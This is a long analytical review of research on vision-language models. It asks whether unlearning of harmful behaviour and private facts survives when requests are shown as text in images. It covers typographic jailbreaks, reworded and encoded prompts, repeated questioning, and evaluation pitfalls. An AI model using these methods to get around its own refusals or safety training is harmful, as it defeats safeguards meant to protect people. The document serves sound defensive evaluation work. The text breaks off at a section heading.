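Balaji and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to subtle, partial answers that the classifier doesn't recognise as harmful. In their discussion of limitations, they instead attribute it to repetitive, broken refusals that the classifier labels as safe. That explanation can't be right under their own rules, because the human raters also had to label broken responses as safe.

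The higher miss rate also distorts comparisons before and after unlearning. If a model gave unsafe answers to 40% of prompts both before and after unlearning, but a classifier detected 51% of those answers before and 26% after, the measured rate would fall from about 20% to about 10%, ignoring false alarms. The near-zero scores on FigStep would stay low even after correcting for missed responses. If LlamaGuard missed 74% of LLaVA-1.5's unsafe responses there, the 0.4% it found would correspond to a true rate of less than 2%.

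The published human ratings don't show whether the behaviours recovered with the varied images are unsafe. Balaji and colleagues say the ratings confirm that the recovered behaviours are really unsafe, and this may be true for the varied images. But they pool the ratings across tests and don't report how many of the rated responses came from the varied images, or how many of those the raters called unsafe.

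It is also unclear which responses the error rates describe. The classifier's agreement, miss rate and 2.9% false-alarm rate are consistent with each other only if about 34% of the responses were unsafe. According to the results table, the rates are based on the 175 shared responses, but 47% of those were unsafe. The rates may instead come from a larger set that includes responses only one student rated.

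### Can one correct for what the classifier missed?

If the classifier misses most unsafe responses after unlearning, its scores on the varied images should be too low, and it is tempting to work out the true values. The responses that it flagged correctly are a share of all flagged responses (the precision) and also a share of all unsafe ones (the recall). With $s$ for the classifier score and $u$ for the true share of unsafe responses,

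$$s\times\text{precision}=u\times\text{recall},\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{s\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, 90% of 16.3% is 14.7%. If that is only 26% of the unsafe responses, the true share is about 56%, which is close to the 58–69% of the headline. The other two models show how little this proves:

| Model | Classifier score | Corrected with 51% recall | Corrected with 26% recall |
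|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.3% | 29% | 56% |
| InstructBLIP | 19.2% | 34% | 66% |
| IDEFICS | 39.4% | 70% | 136% |

The 136% figure is impossible because a model can't give unsafe answers to more than 100% of the images. If the 90% precision holds, LlamaGuard must have caught at least 35% of IDEFICS's unsafe responses. Using the false-alarm rate instead of precision gives 158%, which is also impossible.

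The inputs to the formula come from a mixture of models and tests, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for IDEFICS on these images. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows that a miss rate can vary widely with the subject alone. In 600 responses labelled by people, its automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks overall, but 11.4% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. Precision also varies, because false alarms make up a larger part of what a classifier flags when few responses are unsafe. A precision of 90% may therefore be too high for models after unlearning.

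In the 2024 experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, LlamaGuard reported too little harm before unlearning and, if anything, too much afterward. On typed prompts, volunteers judged 46.2% of the original LLaVA-1.5's responses harmful, compared with 16.2% for LlamaGuard. After unlearning, the figures were 1.9% for the volunteers and 6.0% for LlamaGuard. The volunteers saw only a small sample and the classifier was an older version, but these results do not support assuming that LlamaGuard always misses more harm after unlearning.

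The closest thing to a human check for rendered text comes from volunteers who judged the original LLaVA-1.5 on FigStep images. They put the success rate at 53.8%, which is between the classifier score of 33.8% and the non-refusal score of 85.6% that Balaji and colleagues later measured. The true rate for the varied images probably also lies between the classifier and non-refusal scores, which for LLaVA-1.5 are about 15% and nearly 70%.

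The lower end of the range is more certain. If nine in ten flags are correct, the models gave unsafe answers to at least 15%, 17% and 35% of the varied images. If only half are correct, for instance because the classifier often flagged bare transcriptions, the figures are still about 8%, 10% and 20%. So unlearning on typed text left a substantial gap that FigStep had not revealed, although the evidence isn't strong enough to measure it precisely.

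### Was anything recovered?

A model can only recover a behaviour it once had and then lost, so showing recovery requires scores from before unlearning. Balaji and colleagues report these scores for the typed prompts and for FigStep, but not for the varied images.

Without those scores, one can't calculate the retained share, which is the success rate after unlearning divided by the rate before it. LLaVA-1.5's non-refusal score of 69.2% on the varied images after unlearning could therefore mean that unlearning had some effect or almost none. If the original model scored 95%, it retained 73%, so unlearning had some effect. If it scored 72%, it retained 96%, and unlearning made almost no difference to how it responded to these images.

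In the second case, it would be misleading to say that the images "recovered" anything, because the model would have responded to these requests all along. Unlearning would still have failed, and a company that relied on it would be no better off. But it would never have affected the model's responses to these requests, whereas recovery means that a change of format brings back a suppressed response. To show recovery, one would also need to know that the models refused the same requests when typed.

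FigStep can't supply the missing baseline. These are the classifier scores on FigStep before unlearning, next to those on the varied images after it:

| Model | FigStep, before unlearning | Varied images, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8% | 16.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 19.2% |
| IDEFICS | 0.3% | 39.4% |

With FigStep as the baseline, LLaVA-1.5 would have kept about half of its harmful behaviour, while IDEFICS would have ended up with about 130 times as much as it started with. The IDEFICS figure makes no sense as a measure of recovery. The original IDEFICS model seems likely to have understood little of FigStep, in which case it probably followed some of the varied images better.

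IDEFICS's 39.4% is also higher than the 32.8% it scored on typed harmful prompts before any unlearning. The varied images may contain more direct requests for harmful content than the typed prompts do, or LlamaGuard may have been more likely to flag the responses to them. Unlearning could also have made IDEFICS more likely to answer requests in such images, though there is no particular reason to expect that. Testing the original model on the same images would help to separate these explanations.

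That score should not be difficult to get. Balaji and colleagues say their repository contains the code and images, and that one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough to regenerate their results. They left out the individual responses and LlamaGuard's verdicts because of file size limits, so readers can't check those directly. But all three original models are public, and running them on about a hundred images would show whether unlearning had lowered these scores at all.

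## Is it the image or the wording that brings the answers back?

Balaji and colleagues attribute the high scores on their varied images to how the text looks, and they write in the abstract that the attacks "manipulate the visual presentation of text". But the requests in those images are also worded differently from FigStep's headings and the typed test prompts, so the same wording might have worked just as well as typed text.

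### What the 11 categories change

Here are the categories, sorted by what they change, with harmless examples:

| What changes | Categories | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Direct | "What goes into Aunt Rosa's plum cake?" |
| Framing | Academic, indirect, instructional, continuation, recipe, roleplay, fictional | "In my novel, a baker explains Aunt Rosa's plum cake" |
| Language | Multilingual | The question in Spanish |
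| Spelling or encoding | Obfuscated, encoded | "Wh4t g0es into the c4ke?" |

None of these is a font, size, colour or layout. The images may differ in those ways too, but Balaji and colleagues don't describe any such differences. Gong and colleagues had already varied appearance alone, making versions of FigStep in random colours and three styles of one typeface, and others written by hand.

Only the direct category uses plain questions, so it comes closest to testing the image by itself. Balaji and colleagues don't report results by category. If the categories are about equal in size, each has only eight or nine images. With so few, the true success rate could be as high as a third even if all nine direct images failed to bring back an answer.

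They also don't report results for typed versions of the same requests. Their typed test used prompts from the collection that supplied the unlearning examples, so going from that test to the varied images changes both the wording and the format. The two are hard to separate anyway, because a request wrapped in a story is longer and needs smaller type or more lines to fit on the same square.

### Requests that the model may be unable to decode

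The encoded category uses schemes such as rot13 and base64. Rot13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "plum cake" becomes "cyhz pnxr". Base64 turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. To answer a request encoded this way and shown as an image, a model has to read every character correctly without familiar words to help it, decode the string, and then respond.

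A model with 7 billion parameters probably fails at one of the first two steps. It might then describe the picture as random letters, guess that the text is Welsh, or make up a meaning. Each of these replies would count as a successful attack under the non-refusal score.

If the categories are the same size, the encoded images could add up to 9 percentage points to a model's non-refusal score in this way. Obfuscated text might cause similar confusion, and the score misses refusals in other languages, so the three categories together could add up to 27 points. LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.2%, so the other eight categories would still have to contribute 42 points, which would require non-refusals on 58% of their images. These problems could therefore inflate the score a good deal, but they can't explain all of it.

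The encoded images instead lower the average classifier score, because a model that can't decode a request is unlikely to give a harmful answer to it. If LLaVA-1.5 decoded none of them, its score on the rest would be about 18%, compared with 16.3% overall.

### What happens when only the appearance changes

The largest test of presentation here comes from researchers at Cisco, who used models that had not been unlearned. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four VLMs, first typed and then as black text on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They rendered every prompt at 12 font sizes and sent each image with a neutral instruction to follow what it said. GPT-4o judged the responses and counted any useful harmful detail as a success. Some of the success rates, in percent:

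| Model | Typed | 6 px | 8 px | 10 px | 20 px | 28 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9 | 23.9 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 46.0 |

Putting the prompt in an image didn't help the attacker with any of these models, and it made attacks on GPT-4o and Claude much less successful. Success rose steeply as the text size increased to about 10 pixels, where the models could presumably read it, and changed little after that.

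Distorting the 20-pixel text mostly lowered success as well. Heavy blur cut the success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. Rotating the text 30 degrees roughly halved Mistral's rate and made no difference to GPT-4o's. Claude's fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, though Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it as relatively stable under rotation. Low contrast and inverted colours had only small effects.

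Small differences in these results mean little, because Qwen3-VL scored 48.2% on plain 20-pixel images in the font-size test but 43.4% in the distortion test. In a Cisco blog post, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues say that moderate blur lowered its score by 10 points, but they use the 48.2% as the baseline. Compared with the 43.4% from the distortion test itself, the drop is 5 points.

Once the text was legible, wording made a bigger difference than size. The 1,000 prompts came from four kinds of jailbreak. At 20 pixels, the jailbreaks' success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 38.4% across the four kinds, whereas varying the text size between 10 and 28 pixels changed the overall rate by at most about two points. The kinds may also differ in what they request, which would account for some of that range.

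*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by writing the same 100 harmful requests in four encoded forms. When these were given to Qwen3-VL-8B as text, without any image, the success rate ranged from 17% to 63% depending on the form. This model hadn't undergone unlearning either, but the result shows how much rewording can change the success rate without an image.

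Rendering text as an image doesn't always make models more cautious. *Text2VLM* (2025) moved parts of typed prompts into images and found that refusal rates dropped considerably on some datasets. Its results may differ from Cisco's because it split the requests between text and image, while the Cisco images contained the whole prompt.

The typed message sent with the image also affects how often models refuse. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested combinations of typed queries and several kinds of image on ten models. With a neutral query, the models refused 61–100% of images of harmful text, but with a benign query they refused 10–60%. Balaji and colleagues don't report the typed message they used with their varied images. If it differed from FigStep's, that could be another reason for the difference in scores.

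### Fonts and legibility

Cisco used a single font, and the best evidence on other fonts comes from ordinary questions put to models that hadn't undergone unlearning. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rendered the same questions in a default font, inverted colours, a monospaced font and handwriting. Font choice alone could change accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting lowered it most. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found smaller effects on one model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose accuracy was 3.1 points lower on rendered than on typed questions overall, 7.7 points lower with 9-point type and 9.2 points lower with a brush-style font.

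*Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found no clear effect of font on whether models answer typed and rendered questions consistently. Sun and colleagues suggest that their results differ because they measured accuracy instead of consistency. Another likely reason is that the earlier test used only questions whose text the model had read correctly, which would have excluded any font the model couldn't read. Resolution and text colour still affected consistency under that restriction, so the way text looks can change a model's answer even when the model can read it.

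In 2024, *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* varied the size, opacity and colour of text in images shown to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two of the models that Balaji and colleagues used. But the text consisted of misleading labels, so the test measured how easily the models were distracted, not whether they refused.

People also can't judge by eye whether a model will be able to read an image. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images with one phrase in soft shading and another in thin outlines on top of it. People read both phrases in 96% of the images. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined phrases but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when told how to look for them. Shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels made the outlines vanish, and the models then read at least 93% of the shaded phrases.

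LLaVA-1.5 reduces images to 336 pixels, so Cisco's largest type, 28 pixels high in the original square image, would shrink to about 9 pixels. The thresholds Cisco measured therefore don't apply to this model.

### Harder-to-read text can help or hurt an attack

A request in an image can fail because the model can't read it or because the model refuses it. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) separated these causes using 50 prompts that worked when typed but failed as degraded images. With text 6 pixels high, GPT-4o responded that it couldn't read 35 of them and refused 10. With text 20 pixels high but rotated 90 degrees, it responded that it couldn't read 12 and refused 28.

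If $r$ is the share of requests that a model reads and $a$ is the share of those that it answers harmfully, the success rate is

$$ASR = r \times a$$

Making text harder to read lowers $r$. After unlearning on typed text, it might also raise $a$ if it makes the image's vectors less like the typed-text vectors used in training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlearned model reads 95% of requests in a clean font and answers 10% of those, for a success rate of 9.5%. In an odd font it reads 80% and answers 30% of those, for a rate of 24%. In a nearly illegible font it reads 20% and answers 50% of those, for a rate of 10%. Unlearning works far better on the clean font than on the nearly illegible one, even though their success rates are almost the same, because the model answers a much smaller share of the requests it can read.

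Cisco's results show no clear peak of this kind. Claude's success rate was highest at 10 pixels, but only by about three points. A peak could still exist in unlearned models, since the models Cisco tested may have had safety training that included images.

### A blank image can change the answer

A simpler difference between typed and rendered requests is that only rendered ones include an image. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of including one by attaching a plain white picture to otherwise unchanged typed requests. The rate of harmful answers rose by 33 percentage points on Pixtral-12B, from 48% to 81%, and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5, one of the three models Balaji and colleagues applied unlearning to.

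Other models became more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from answering 18% of a set of harmful requests to answering none. It also refused 63% of harmless questions on sensitive topics, up from 12%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no clear change.

The content of an irrelevant image could also matter. A rendered caption about a mountain landscape raised Claude's refusal rate on the harmless questions by 28 percentage points compared with a blank image of the same size. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was one point.

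If an unlearned LLaVA-1.5 answered more requests shown as images than typed ones, the cause might be the presence of any image, regardless of the words in it. An experiment therefore needs a third version that pairs the typed request with a blank image.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could use 100 harmful requests on topics that the unlearning examples covered, each written in a plain and a reworded form. Both the original model and the unlearned one would receive each form as typed text, as an image in a standard font and as an image in an altered font. People would then judge the responses.

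The following table uses invented shares of harmful answers for two models, A and B. Both models have the same share before unlearning, to keep the table short.

| Request | Before unlearning | Model A, after | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, plain | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Typed, reworded | 60% | 38% | 4% |
| Standard font, plain | 50% | 4% | 36% |
| Standard font, reworded | 60% | 40% | 40% |
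| Handwriting, plain | 20% | 1% | 18% |
| Handwriting, reworded | 24% | 16% | 21% |

A study that compared only plain typed requests with reworded requests rendered as images in a standard font would find the same rise in both models, from 2% to 40%, but the causes differ. In model A, the rise comes mainly from rewording, which adds 36 percentage points whether the request is typed or rendered in that font, while rendering adds only two. In model B, it comes mainly from rendering, which adds 34 points to plain requests and 36 to reworded ones, while rewording adds two to four.

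Another possibility is that neither change does much alone. If rewording and rendering each gave 4% but the two together gave 40%, the failure would depend on the combination.

The scores before unlearning are needed to interpret the handwriting results. After unlearning, Model B gives harmful answers to 18% of plain requests in handwriting, half as many as in the standard font. But it gave harmful answers to only 20% of the handwritten requests before unlearning, so its retained share is 90%, compared with 72% for the standard font. The handwriting score is lower because the model reads fewer of the requests, even though unlearning suppresses a smaller share of the harmful answers.

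The typed requests should come with a blank image, and the accompanying message should be as similar as possible in every version. Asking the original and unlearned models to transcribe each image would show which requests they can read. Testing harmless requests in the same formats would show whether a model scores low because it refuses everything.

Every request appears in every version, so one can compare two versions at a time and count only the requests whose outcome changes, as Zhang and colleagues did. Suppose six requests succeed only as images and none succeeds only when typed. If the format made no difference, a split that uneven would have about a 3% chance of occurring.

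FigStep roughly shows what happens with plain requests in a standard font. After unlearning, LLaVA-1.5's classifier score on FigStep was 0.4%, so putting a blunt request in an image wasn't enough to get a harmful answer. LLaVA-1.5 therefore looks more like model A, or like the case in which wording and rendering work only together, than like model B. InstructBLIP's results suggest the same pattern. IDEFICS scored too low on FigStep before unlearning for its results to be informative. The inference is weaker if the models learned to refuse anything in FigStep's layout.

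Choosing between the remaining explanations requires scores for typed, reworded requests. For an experiment on models unlearned with images, Balaji and colleagues wrote 72 suitable prompts in six styles, including academic, indirect, instructional and fictional. They report no results for these prompts on the models unlearned with typed text, but running them would require no new images or further training.

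## Does the knowledge survive, or does only the refusal fail?

A harmful answer to an image prompt shows that an unlearned model has stopped refusing. The model may still lack the content that unlearning was meant to remove, because it can generate an answer without that content.

Suppose a model refuses typed questions about Aunt Rosa's plum cake, and someone then shows it the question as an image:

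| Response to the image | Did the refusal fail? | Does the model still have the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot assist with this" | No | Impossible to tell |
| "Butter, sugar and flour" | Yes | No sign of it |
| "Plums, rye flour and cardamom" | Yes | Yes |

The non-refusal score counts the last two responses the same way. The classifier score has a similar weakness, because LlamaGuard classifies responses by whether they are unsafe and doesn't check whether they are correct. A model could make up lock-picking steps that don't work, and the classifier might still flag them.

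Harmful requests also don't come with a list of facts for researchers to check. A model that had never seen the examples Balaji and colleagues used for unlearning might answer the test prompts just as well, so their experiments mainly show that refusals fail. A correct and detailed answer would also be evidence of knowledge, but neither of their scores measures correctness.

### A refusal can hide an intact answer

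*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) makes the same distinction among methods for text-only models. Some try to delete knowledge by changing the weights, while others make the model refuse when a prompt seems to concern the unlearned content.

Multiple-choice questions can show whether a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B four-option questions about invented people and didn't let it refuse. One of the methods they tested, steering, pushes the model's internal activations towards refusal. The steered model did well on ordinary questions but still chose the correct option 45.83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their percentages fit a set of 120 questions, on which guessing would rarely get more than a third right.

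They also tested the two parts of their method separately. One trains the model to lower the probability of the private answer, and the other trains it to say that it doesn't have the information. With only the refusal training, the model's refusals scored 4.10 out of 5 for quality, but it still chose the correct option half the time. With only the probability training, it did so 58.33% of the time. Using both lowered this to 15.83%. A model can therefore refuse well and still retain the answer, and lowering the probability of the answer's words doesn't reliably remove it either.

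Multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much knowledge survives unlearning if it isn't compared with the model's score before it learned the facts. *OFFSIDE* (2025) taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B false transfer rumours and other details about 80 footballers, which raised the rate at which it chose the target answer from 49.4% to 64.4%. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know", then cut the factual score of its written answers from 9.86 to 1.59 out of 10, but the model still chose the target answer 62.9% of the time. It therefore kept 13.5 of the 15 points it had gained, so the better estimate of how much survived is 90%. Dividing 62.9 by 64.4 gives 98%, but that counts the 49.4% the model scored before training as surviving knowledge.

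Written answers separate knowledge from guesswork better than multiple-choice answers do. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 that had learned a set of invented profiles with versions that hadn't. They measured how well each metric distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604, while BLEU, which compares the wording of a written answer with the true one, scored 0.910.

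### Fifty people who don't exist

The clearest test of rendered questions requires written answers about invented people. It uses S-MLLMUn Bench, which Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*. The benchmark has 1,000 profiles, each with a computer-generated face and private details such as a name, age, birthplace and salary. For visual variety, each profile also includes a medical image of an eye and a description of the image.

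Researchers first fine-tune a VLM on all the profiles, using questions in a fixed format, then pick 5%, 10% or 15% of the people for it to forget. The unlearning method may use only an equally small sample of the people the model should remember, since a company would rarely have all its old training data. The test questions are worded differently, so a model can't pass by refusing only the exact sentences from its training.

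Some test questions include a picture of a face and ask for a private detail, such as the person's profession. Others ask for private details in text alone. A third group asks about visible details in the picture, such as the person's clothes, to check that the model can still understand images.

*Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark with Gemma4-E4B, a small open VLM. Its test of rendered questions covers the smallest forget set, 50 people, with 350 questions that include a picture and 300 that don't. An answer counts as correct if it contains the private keywords, such as "Quantum Research Analyst".

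Gemma4-E4B answered none of the 650 questions correctly before it was fine-tuned on the profiles, and about 82% afterward. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model learned the fact from the profiles, whereas a harmful answer isn't good evidence that it learned from the PKU-SafeRLHF examples.

They compared five unlearning methods in this test:

- IDK tuning trains the model to reply with some version of "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten people.
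- SMFA uses similar refusals, then cancels large weight changes that conflict with changes learned from people the model should remember.
- UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the private answer has a lower probability.
- ASU also has the model imitate a copy, but one whose attention is spread more evenly, so that it recalls less.
- FPD, their own new method, uses a copy in which some strongly active internal units are switched off.

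SMFA comes from the same research group, which also built the benchmark.

### Asking again in an image

In the rendered-question attack, Gu and colleagues turned all 650 questions into images. They put each question without a picture on a white canvas of 1,024 by 384 pixels, and each of the others on a canvas of 1,024 by 640 pixels with its original picture. They also sent a short typed message asking the model to read and answer the question shown. The message didn't repeat any of the question's text.

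The adversarial-prompt attack kept the questions as typed text and put each into four forms, for a total of 2,600 prompts. One form ended with "Sure, the answer is:", and another began with an instruction to answer directly. The third asked the model to play an archivist checking a biographical record, and the fourth added a sentence identifying the person or picture.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The column for direct questions combines the scores for questions with and without pictures.

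| Model | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Rendered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.8 | 79.38 | 29.38 |
| SMFA | 52.9 | 57.54 | 17.23 |
| UNDIAL | 36.8 | 37.27 | 18.31 |
| ASU | 28.2 | 27.92 | 12.77 |
| IDK tuning | 2.8 | 12.38 | 8.00 |
| FPD | 6.8 | 8.23 | 9.23 |

By these scores, rendering looks like the weaker attack on every method except FPD, but it was already much weaker before any unlearning. The original model answered only 29.38% of the rendered questions, so no unlearning method had much to remove.

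### What share survived?

Dividing by the rate before unlearning gives the retained share, which takes the different starting points into account. For UNDIAL,

$$\frac{37.27}{79.38}=47\%\quad\text{with adversarial prompts,}\qquad \frac{18.31}{29.38}=62\%\quad\text{with rendered questions.}$$

The same calculation for all five methods gives:

| Method | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Rendered questions |
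|---|---|---|---|
| SMFA | 65% | 72% | 59% |
| UNDIAL | 45% | 47% | 62% |
| ASU | 34% | 35% | 43% |
| IDK tuning | 3% | 16% | 27% |
| FPD | 8% | 10% | 31% |

Unlearning suppressed a smaller share of what the model could originally answer when questions were shown as images than when they were posed as adversarial prompts. This held for four of the five methods, all except SMFA.

As with harmful requests, success depends on the share of questions the model can read, $r$, and the share of those it answers correctly, $a$, so

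$$\text{retained share}=\frac{r_{after}\,a_{after}}{r_{before}\,a_{before}}$$

Reading ability cancels out of the comparison only if unlearning leaves it unchanged. Unlearning may have weakened it here, because all five methods lowered Gemma4-E4B's accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from 53.35% to between 39.69% and 45.36%. If the models also became worse at reading, their scores on questions shown as images understate how much they could still recall.

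Attacks are much harder to interpret without a starting rate. Zeng and colleagues report none for the four kinds of adversarial prompt they tried on a model unlearned with SMFA. The model answered these prompts less accurately than plain questions. For example, adding distracting text lowered the factual score for questions about pictures from 4.73 to 2.89 out of 10. The model may have had little knowledge left to recover, or the prompts may have confused it.

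### Which answers did the images bring back?

A high retained share doesn't always mean that the attack uncovered anything. After UNDIAL, the model could still answer 239 of the 650 direct questions, so much of what it revealed through images may have been accessible without them.

IDK tuning is the clearest case of recovery. After it, the model correctly answered 18 questions asked directly and 52 shown as images. If both tests used the same questions, as the counts indicate, the model answered at least 34 of them correctly only when they were shown as images. The refusal had hidden these answers without removing them.

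The original model may have answered rendered questions only when it knew the facts especially well, and such facts may survive unlearning better however the question is presented. This could explain much of the difference between rendered and direct questions for some methods, but not for IDK tuning. The original model answered 191 rendered questions. Even if all 18 direct answers that survived IDK tuning were to those same questions, the direct survival rate would be only 9%, well below the 27% for rendered questions.

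FPD doesn't train the model to refuse. In the example that Gu and colleagues print, the model instead gives a wrong answer, calling a quantum research analyst a "Wildlife Conservationist". After FPD, the model answered 60 questions correctly when they were rendered as images and 44 when they were asked directly, and a failed refusal is unlikely to explain the extra correct answers. But the difference could be chance, depending on how much the two sets of correct answers overlap.

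Repeating a direct question can also get past IDK tuning, and it recovers more answers than using images. Gu and colleagues asked each question five times, letting the model vary its response. The IDK-tuned model answered 72 questions (11.08%) correctly at least once. For UNDIAL, the figure was 55.85%, although only 34.37% of its individual responses were correct. Ordinary questions could therefore still recover some private facts that asking once had missed.

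IDK tuning also made the model refuse too much. When asked what a person in a photo was wearing, it replied that it wasn't equipped to answer. Its recall of people it was supposed to remember fell from 83% to 44% on questions with a picture and from 81% to 51% on questions without one. Some of its failures on rendered questions may therefore be general refusals, in which case the model retains more of the private facts than the test detected.

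### How far can one trust these shares?

The biggest difficulty is that the original model knew the answers to about 82% of the questions but gave only 29.38% when the questions were rendered as images. If reading were the only obstacle, it would have read just 36% of them. It may instead have read most of them and failed to connect the words with facts it had learned in another format. Gu and colleagues don't report whether the models could transcribe the images.

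The single reported score also combines two different changes. In questions without a picture, everything the model uses to identify the person moves from typed text into an image. In questions about a face, the photo already held that information, so only the request for a detail moves. Face questions are the larger group, and without separate results, one can't tell whether rendered text caused most of the extra recall or whether putting the photo on a larger canvas also contributed.

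Gu and colleagues report no error bars. Treating the questions as independent gives rough 95% intervals for the rendered shares of 51–76% for UNDIAL, 34–55% for ASU, 20–36% for IDK tuning and 24–41% for FPD. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since there are 13 questions about each person and their answers may be related. If the questions are independent, the gap between rendered questions and adversarial prompts is well beyond chance for IDK tuning and FPD, and probably real for UNDIAL, but the gaps for ASU and SMFA could be noise.

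The zero score before fine-tuning is a slightly low baseline. That model hadn't been trained on any of the profiles, so it had no information about what sort of professions or birthplaces they contained. A model trained on the other 950 people might guess some answers correctly. If it guessed 6% of answers correctly in both attacks, subtracting those guesses would erase the difference between the attacks for IDK tuning, though not for UNDIAL or FPD.

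All the attack results come from one model, Gemma4-E4B, and one forget set, and the methods can behave very differently elsewhere. On direct questions, Gemma4-E4B kept 65% of its correct answers after SMFA and 34% after ASU. The order reversed on Qwen3.5-9B, the other model tested, which kept 12% after SMFA and 79% after ASU. There are no reported attack results for Qwen3.5-9B.

The strength of the training also matters. With a weaker setting of ASU, Gemma4-E4B still recalled 77% of the private details when asked with a picture. A stronger setting reduced this to zero, but it also reduced recall for people the model should have remembered to 17%. The retained share of 43% therefore applies to one setting of ASU, and another could have placed the method above or below the others.

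### Other tests with writing in images

Chen, He and colleagues included FigStep-style images among their attacks, using them to ask for forgotten facts instead of harmful instructions. However, they combined the results with those of four other attacks into one score, where a higher number means the attacks recovered less. A model that had learned all the profiles scored 0.631 and one that had never learned the profiles to be forgotten scored 0.688, which leaves little room to distinguish between unlearning methods.

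Six of the ten methods fell between those two scores, and four scored above the model that had never learned the facts. Scoring above that model doesn't necessarily mean better forgetting. Gradient ascent reached 0.971, but its score for general usefulness was only 0.066, so the model was probably failing to answer much of anything.

Some of the pictures in *OFFSIDE* contained a false claim about a footballer's transfer, and none of its five unlearning methods stopped the models from repeating such claims. This doesn't show that the knowledge survived unlearning because, as *OFFSIDE* points out, the models could read each claim off the picture. The rendered questions about the 50 invented people don't have this problem, because they ask for a fact without showing it. To check the footballer result, one could show the same pictures to the model before it has learned any rumours and count how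 often it repeats them.

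## Where inside the model does unlearning take effect?

A test score shows whether a model refuses, but not which part of the model learned to refuse. An unlearned VLM might block a forbidden request at the image encoder, or it might process the request as before and behave differently only when it starts to answer. To find out, Balaji and colleagues ran unlearning in the opposite direction, trained one part of each model at a time, and compared the models' internals before and after.

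### From images to typed text

For the reverse experiment they took 1,500 harmful examples from JailBreakV, which combines typed jailbreaks with pictures, and used ordinary questions about photographs as the benign examples. The added matrices again sat only in the language model. They tested each model on 1,000 other JailBreakV prompts and on 72 typed prompts, which cover 12 topics in six styles. In percent, before and after unlearning:

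| Model | Test | Non-refusal score | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | JailBreakV | 64.1 → 0.3 | 51.1 → 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Typed | 73.6 → 40.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP | JailBreakV | 90.1 → 0.7 | 26.9 → 1.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Typed | 95.2 → 3.1 | 15.3 → 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | JailBreakV | 76.5 → 0.0 | 28.5 → 7.9 |
| IDEFICS | Typed | 100 → 31.9 | 31.9 → 9.7 |

All three models nearly stopped complying with JailBreakV prompts, but only InstructBLIP did the same with typed prompts. On those, LLaVA-1.5 retained 55% of its non-refusal score and IDEFICS 32%. The classifier scores are based on few responses. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 26 of 72 responses to 10, and InstructBLIP's from 11 to two. Some of LLaVA-1.5's non-refusals are probably responses that repeat "I don't know" over and over, which the phrase list misses.

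Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers less well from images to text than from text to images, but this difference could come from the tests. For LLaVA-1.5, they compare the 13.9% in this table with the 0.4% on FigStep after typed unlearning. FigStep has only one style of request, while the typed prompts have six. When both tests use varied requests, the order reverses. After typed unlearning, every model had a higher classifier score on the varied images than on the typed prompts in this table, though that comparison is also unfair because the images include encodings and foreign languages.

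Better evidence that direction matters comes from experiments on unlearning facts. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) taught one model facts through written descriptions and another through images, then had each unlearn them using text and using images. When unlearning used the kind of input from which the model had learned, accuracy fell by similar amounts on both text and image questions. When it used the other kind, the effect carried over unequally. LLaVA-1.5's language model presumably learned most of its harmful content from text, so this result would favour unlearning with typed text.

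The reverse experiment also mixes images and text. Hu and colleagues had found that a classifier judged JailBreakV prompts about equally harmful with and without their pictures, so the "image" training included a good deal of harmful typed text. LLaVA-1.5 may have learned to refuse such text only when a picture comes with it. Sending the model only the typed part of the JailBreakV prompts would test this.

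### Training one part at a time

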